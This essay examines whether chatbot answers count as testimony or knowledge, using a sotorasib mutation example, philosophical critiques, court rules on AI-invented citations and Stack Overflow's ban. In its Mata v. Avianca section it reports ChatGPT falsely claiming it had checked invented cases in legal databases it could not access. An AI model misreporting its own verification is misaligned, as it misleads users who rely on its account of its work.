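A chatbot's answer is harder to interpret than a clock's reading. The daughter can't round "KRAS G12C" to something safer, because G12D is a different mutation, not a slightly inaccurate version of G12C. She can read the answer as "this is what the model produces for this question, and it is usually right about such things", and then decide whether "usually" is good enough for her purpose.

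Iizuka also calculates how much a reader's own judgement might help. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and its user believes 90% of its true statements but only 10% of its false ones. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 93\%$$

So a mediocre source can lead to mostly true beliefs, but this depends on the 90% figure, which Iizuka presents as an assumption that only experiments can settle. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did only slightly better than chance. If a reader recognised true and false statements only 60% of the time, 69% of her beliefs would be true. If she posted everything she believed, each claim would have the same 69% chance of being true, however sincere she was.

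### Learning from reliable statements

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that hearers learn from what speakers state, not from what they believe. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately because that is her job. The pupils come to know things that the teacher doesn't believe and so, on most accounts, doesn't know.

If a teacher's beliefs don't matter, whether a model has any may not matter either. Freiman notes that Lackey also counts a communication as testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, whether or not the speaker meant it to. But Lackey limits testimony to persons, because only they have the intentions, desires and goals that affect how far we should believe them. So a chatbot's answer isn't testimony by her account, even if it might otherwise seem to qualify. Her point about reliable statements can still apply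 to it.

The sotorasib answer's reliability depends on how consistently the model would repeat it if asked again. A model that answers G12C 99 times in 100 is like the teacher, but one that alternates between G12C and G12D is not. The daughter can't tell from one answer which kind of model she is using.

The teacher also has good textbooks. Her lessons are accurate because she passes on what biologists found, and she would do so just as accurately next year. A chatbot that opens the drug's official label and reports it correctly is quite similar to her, but one that answers only from its training has no such source to consult.

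Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, objects that her view separates being a reliable believer from being a reliable testifier. In people the two usually go together, and hearers depend on that. For language models the separation seems to be an advantage, because we can assess how reliable a model's statements are without first deciding what it believes.

### The charge of "bullshit"

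Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements that people make without concern for whether they are true, whereas a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Several philosophers have applied the term to everything language models write, including the correct answers. They object to calling false answers "hallucinations" because the word implies that something has gone wrong, although the model produces true and false answers by the same process.

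Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a chatbot has a model of how people talk and no independent model of the world. Asking it to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt. He imagines a chess program trained on everything people have written about chess, including games, commentary and gossip. It might play quite well, but it would sometimes make an illegal move or produce a story about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

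An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues weakens the claim that a chatbot can represent only words. They trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that this model saw only game records, whereas a chatbot's training mixes games with the history of Othello and essays on Shakespeare. That difference may explain why a chatbot plays worse, but Magnus also concedes by this reply that learning to predict a record can produce a model of the thing recorded.

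GPT-5-mini abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is further evidence against complete indifference to truth. Post-training that rewards correct results in mathematics and code is also evidence against it. Magnus tested ChatGPT in 2023, before most of these developments. His defenders could still argue, perhaps rightly, that rewarding a model for being correct doesn't make it care about being correct.

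Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. Models can do this, but with appropriate guardrails they don't have to, so whether a model bullshits depends on how it works, just as it varies from person to person. By her definition, the sotorasib answer might be bullshit from one chatbot and not from another that checked it against a drug database before displaying it, though the daughter would see the same words from both.

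Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts the charge that AI produces bullshit and asks whether people can learn from bullshit anyway. He first considers a liar, a friend known for always understating how much he sleeps. If the friend claims three hours, a listener can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and is just naming a low number, the listener can infer nothing.

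Landes then imagines standing in front of Monet's haystacks and saying, to sound clever, that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and sees that this is true. When he admits that he made it up, she still knows it, because she has seen it for herself. Landes concludes that people can learn from bullshit about anything within their "epistemic reach", meaning anything they could find out for themselves with enough effort.

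The daughter can't observe a mutation herself, but she can read the drug's label. Once she has read it, she no longer depends on the chatbot, which only helped her know what to look for.

Landes is less convincing when he suggests that a statement made without concern for the truth has no connection to it. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, yet its readings are excellent evidence, and a model's answers can be evidence in the same way. The charge of bullshit is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as an honest witness, but it isn't a measure of how often the chatbot is right.

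### How people usually judge a source

Magnus makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on the word. He begins with an online shop whose website lists a product as out of stock. He believes it without checking, although he knows it could be wrong, and asks whether a chatbot deserves even that much trust. He then goes through five ways in which people judge claims they find online:

- They consider the source's authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, because it treats quotations, facts and casual talk as the same kind of material.
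- They notice whether the writer sounds like an expert, which tells them little about a chatbot.
- They ask whether the claim is plausible. Magnus thinks this can only rule answers out. ChatGPT once told him that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis, which the name alone shows to be wrong.
- They test the source on things they already know. ChatGPT answered well about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, and then produced several paragraphs on the thesis that were often terrible. When Magnus asked about the thesis in a new chat, it answered that it had no information.
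- They look for the same claim in several sources. More chatbots add little, and Magnus asks why anyone who also consults traditional sources needs the chatbot at all.

Most of these don't help the daughter either. G12C and G12D look equally plausible to a non-expert, and correct answers about her father's other medicines would be only weak evidence about this one. Looking elsewhere does help. She still had a reason to use the chatbot, which Magnus questions, because before she asked it she might not have known that drugs target particular mutations or what to search for.

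Magnus also doubts that anyone could state a useful error rate, since chatbots change constantly and do better on some topics than others. Benchmarks that test current models by subject now partly address this objection. He acknowledges that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can never deserve trust. People had similar worries about Wikipedia and came to accept it partly because its editors adopted policies that made misinformation harder to add. He advises people to trust a chatbot only if they can clearly explain why they trust it.

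### New evidence, or evidence about evidence

Historians have begun to use generative AI to reconstruct artefacts that no longer exist. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn (2025) ask whether these reconstructions are evidence or only hypotheses that still need evidence. They argue that the reconstructions can at least be higher-order evidence (evidence about other evidence) and may also be new, synthetic evidence.

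If one word of a letter has been burnt away, a model trained on the writer's surviving letters might fill the gap with "harvest". Its answer indicates how strongly those letters support that word, which a historian might not have been able to judge by reading them. Unlike a second copy of the letter, the answer does not record what the writer wrote there.

The sotorasib answer is similarly evidence about evidence. It suggests that sources linking the drug to G12C exist, which is useful to someone who has none of them, but it adds nothing to what researchers know about the drug. If a member of the patients' group has already posted the official label, the chatbot's agreement should hardly raise anyone's confidence. The chatbot probably learned the fact from documents that repeat the label, so counting both would count the same evidence twice.

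### The people and checks around the model

All these arguments are about what a model is, which Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, think is the wrong focus. They object that critics compare a model on its own with a person who has colleagues, records and institutions to correct her. People reason badly, misread situations and express too much confidence, and much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and review.

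On their view, knowledge comes from the whole practice of using a tool. A telescope perceives nothing and a database doesn't remember in the human sense, but both contribute to knowledge because people have established what may go into them, how to check the results and who is responsible for using them. Assessing a language model likewise requires asking what task people have given it, under what constraints, and who verifies the result.

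The sentence "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" therefore has little standing in the daughter's chat window, where it comes with no source and there is no one to check it. It has a lot when the same model produces it in a hospital where a pharmacist compares each answer with the official label and signs it.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a similar example from a laboratory. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated test with logs and standards that would expose an error, or from a text-only model that produces it because such numbers are common in lab reports. It may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to notice if it isn't. Reynolds asks whether a new discrepancy could reach the system and lead to a correction. If the regulator changed sotorasib's label yesterday, a chatbot without web search could not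 reflect the change.

Reynolds also limits how much of a system's surroundings should count. Correct information in a library, for example, can't repair a chatbot's answer if the chatbot never receives it. Without this limit, a company could abuse Cabitza and Colombo's view by citing "human oversight" that no one carries out. The hospital's answer has standing because the pharmacist actually opens the label.

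*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, proposes basing trust in an AI system on its demonstrated competence, how easily others can find its errors, and whether its conduct shows good habits of inquiry. None of these criteria requires the system to have beliefs. Google sells AI systems, so it has an obvious interest in standards of trust that don't require someone to answer for each statement. Still, outsiders can test all three properties, unlike a model's sincerity. An answer without sources does badly on the second criterion because it gives the reader nothing to check it against.

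### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have mostly focused on who signed the document rather than on the philosophical question of whether an AI answer is testimony. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Magnus, one of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, which it could not consult. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000.

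The judge objected that the lawyers had failed in their duty to make sure their filings were accurate, and had stood by the cases after the other side could not find them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as she can tell after reasonable inquiry. The lawyers would have had the same duty if a trainee had invented the cases.

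Many lawyers, and people representing themselves, have since made the same mistake. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material, which contained hundreds by the end of 2025. Penalties include warnings, fines and referral to a professional body. The database only includes cases that someone noticed and a court wrote about, so it doesn't show what share of filings contain invented material.

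If ChatGPT had given the lawyers real cases, no one would have fined them, although they would have been just as careless. A lawyer who gets a correct citation from a chatbot can easily read the decision and cite it directly, without mentioning the chatbot as a source of law.

### Machine output as evidence at a trial

A lawyer vouches for the law cited in a brief, but when AI output is offered as evidence of what happened, the machine itself may be the source. In US federal courts, the rule against hearsay applies to statements made by a person outside the courtroom, partly because the other side can't cross-examine that person. A machine isn't a person, so output that it generates itself generally falls outside the rule. This matches the view of philosophers who deny that machines testify, but it also means that the output escapes one of the main checks on testimony.

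Expert testimony must also satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires that an expert's opinion help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting a program's conclusion without an expert.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap, and took public comments until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same evidence from a witness would fall under Rule 702. A court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments", which would include a thermometer. The rule would take effect only if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress doesn't block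 it.

The main argument for the rule is that a conclusion shouldn't face less scrutiny because it came from a machine. Opponents reply that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence. Some also fear that the rule would encourage the practice it is meant to control, because it describes how to present an AI system's conclusion without an expert whom the other side can question. The word "simple" is also hard to define, since many ordinary devices now contain complicated software.

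Suppose a party offered a printout of the chatbot's answer to prove which mutation sotorasib targets. Under the draft rule, that party would have to show that the chatbot's method was reliable and was applied reliably to this question. That would be very difficult for a commercial chatbot whose training text outsiders can't inspect. The court would probably exclude the answer even though it is correct, but this would matter little, because a pharmacologist could testify to the same fact and explain how she knows it.

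### A website's rule

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. The site said the answers were often wrong, but typically looked good and were very easy to produce. People who couldn't check them, or didn't intend to, were posting thousands of them. Finding an error often took a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers who did this work couldn't keep up.

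Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers applied to correct ones too. If the person who posts an answer doesn't know whether it is right, a volunteer still has to spend time checking it, so the site objected to shifting that work onto volunteers as much as to inaccuracy. A court can require a lawyer to do the checking because it knows her name and can fine her. Many Stack Overflow users have pseudonyms and lose little if they post something false, which leaves the site with few options besides a ban.

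Enforcing a ban on AI answers requires someone to recognise them. In 2023 Stack Overflow restricted how its moderators could remove suspected AI answers, arguing that moderators were wrongly accusing people. Many moderators went on strike that summer. In August the two sides agreed on what could count as grounds for removal, and the ban stayed in place.

### What someone who passes on an answer must vouch for

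The daughter can word her post in several ways, and each commits her to something different. If she writes "A chatbot told me that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, and I haven't checked", she vouches only for what appeared on her screen, which would be true even if the chatbot's answer were false. This wording is honest, but it leaves the group to check the claim, and the next person to repeat it may omit the warning.

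If she writes "According to the official label, sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", she must have opened the label and found that there, because a chatbot's mention of a label isn't enough. She should also check that the label is the current one for her country, since other families may act on what she writes.

If she simply writes "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", she presents the claim as something she knows. Her readers will assume she has a reason she could give if asked, and "the chatbot said so" is a poor reason to offer after someone has relied on the claim. Disclosing that she used AI doesn't make her less responsible for it. Reynolds names the language models that helped draft and edit *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, and in the same note takes responsibility for all its claims and errors.

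She also has to be available to answer questions afterwards. Suppose another member replies that her own mother's tumour has the G12D mutation and asks whether the drug would help. The daughter should be able to point to the relevant part of the label, or admit that she doesn't know and suggest asking that mother's oncologist. If she pastes the question into the chatbot and posts its answer, the other family still has no one who can answer for the claim.
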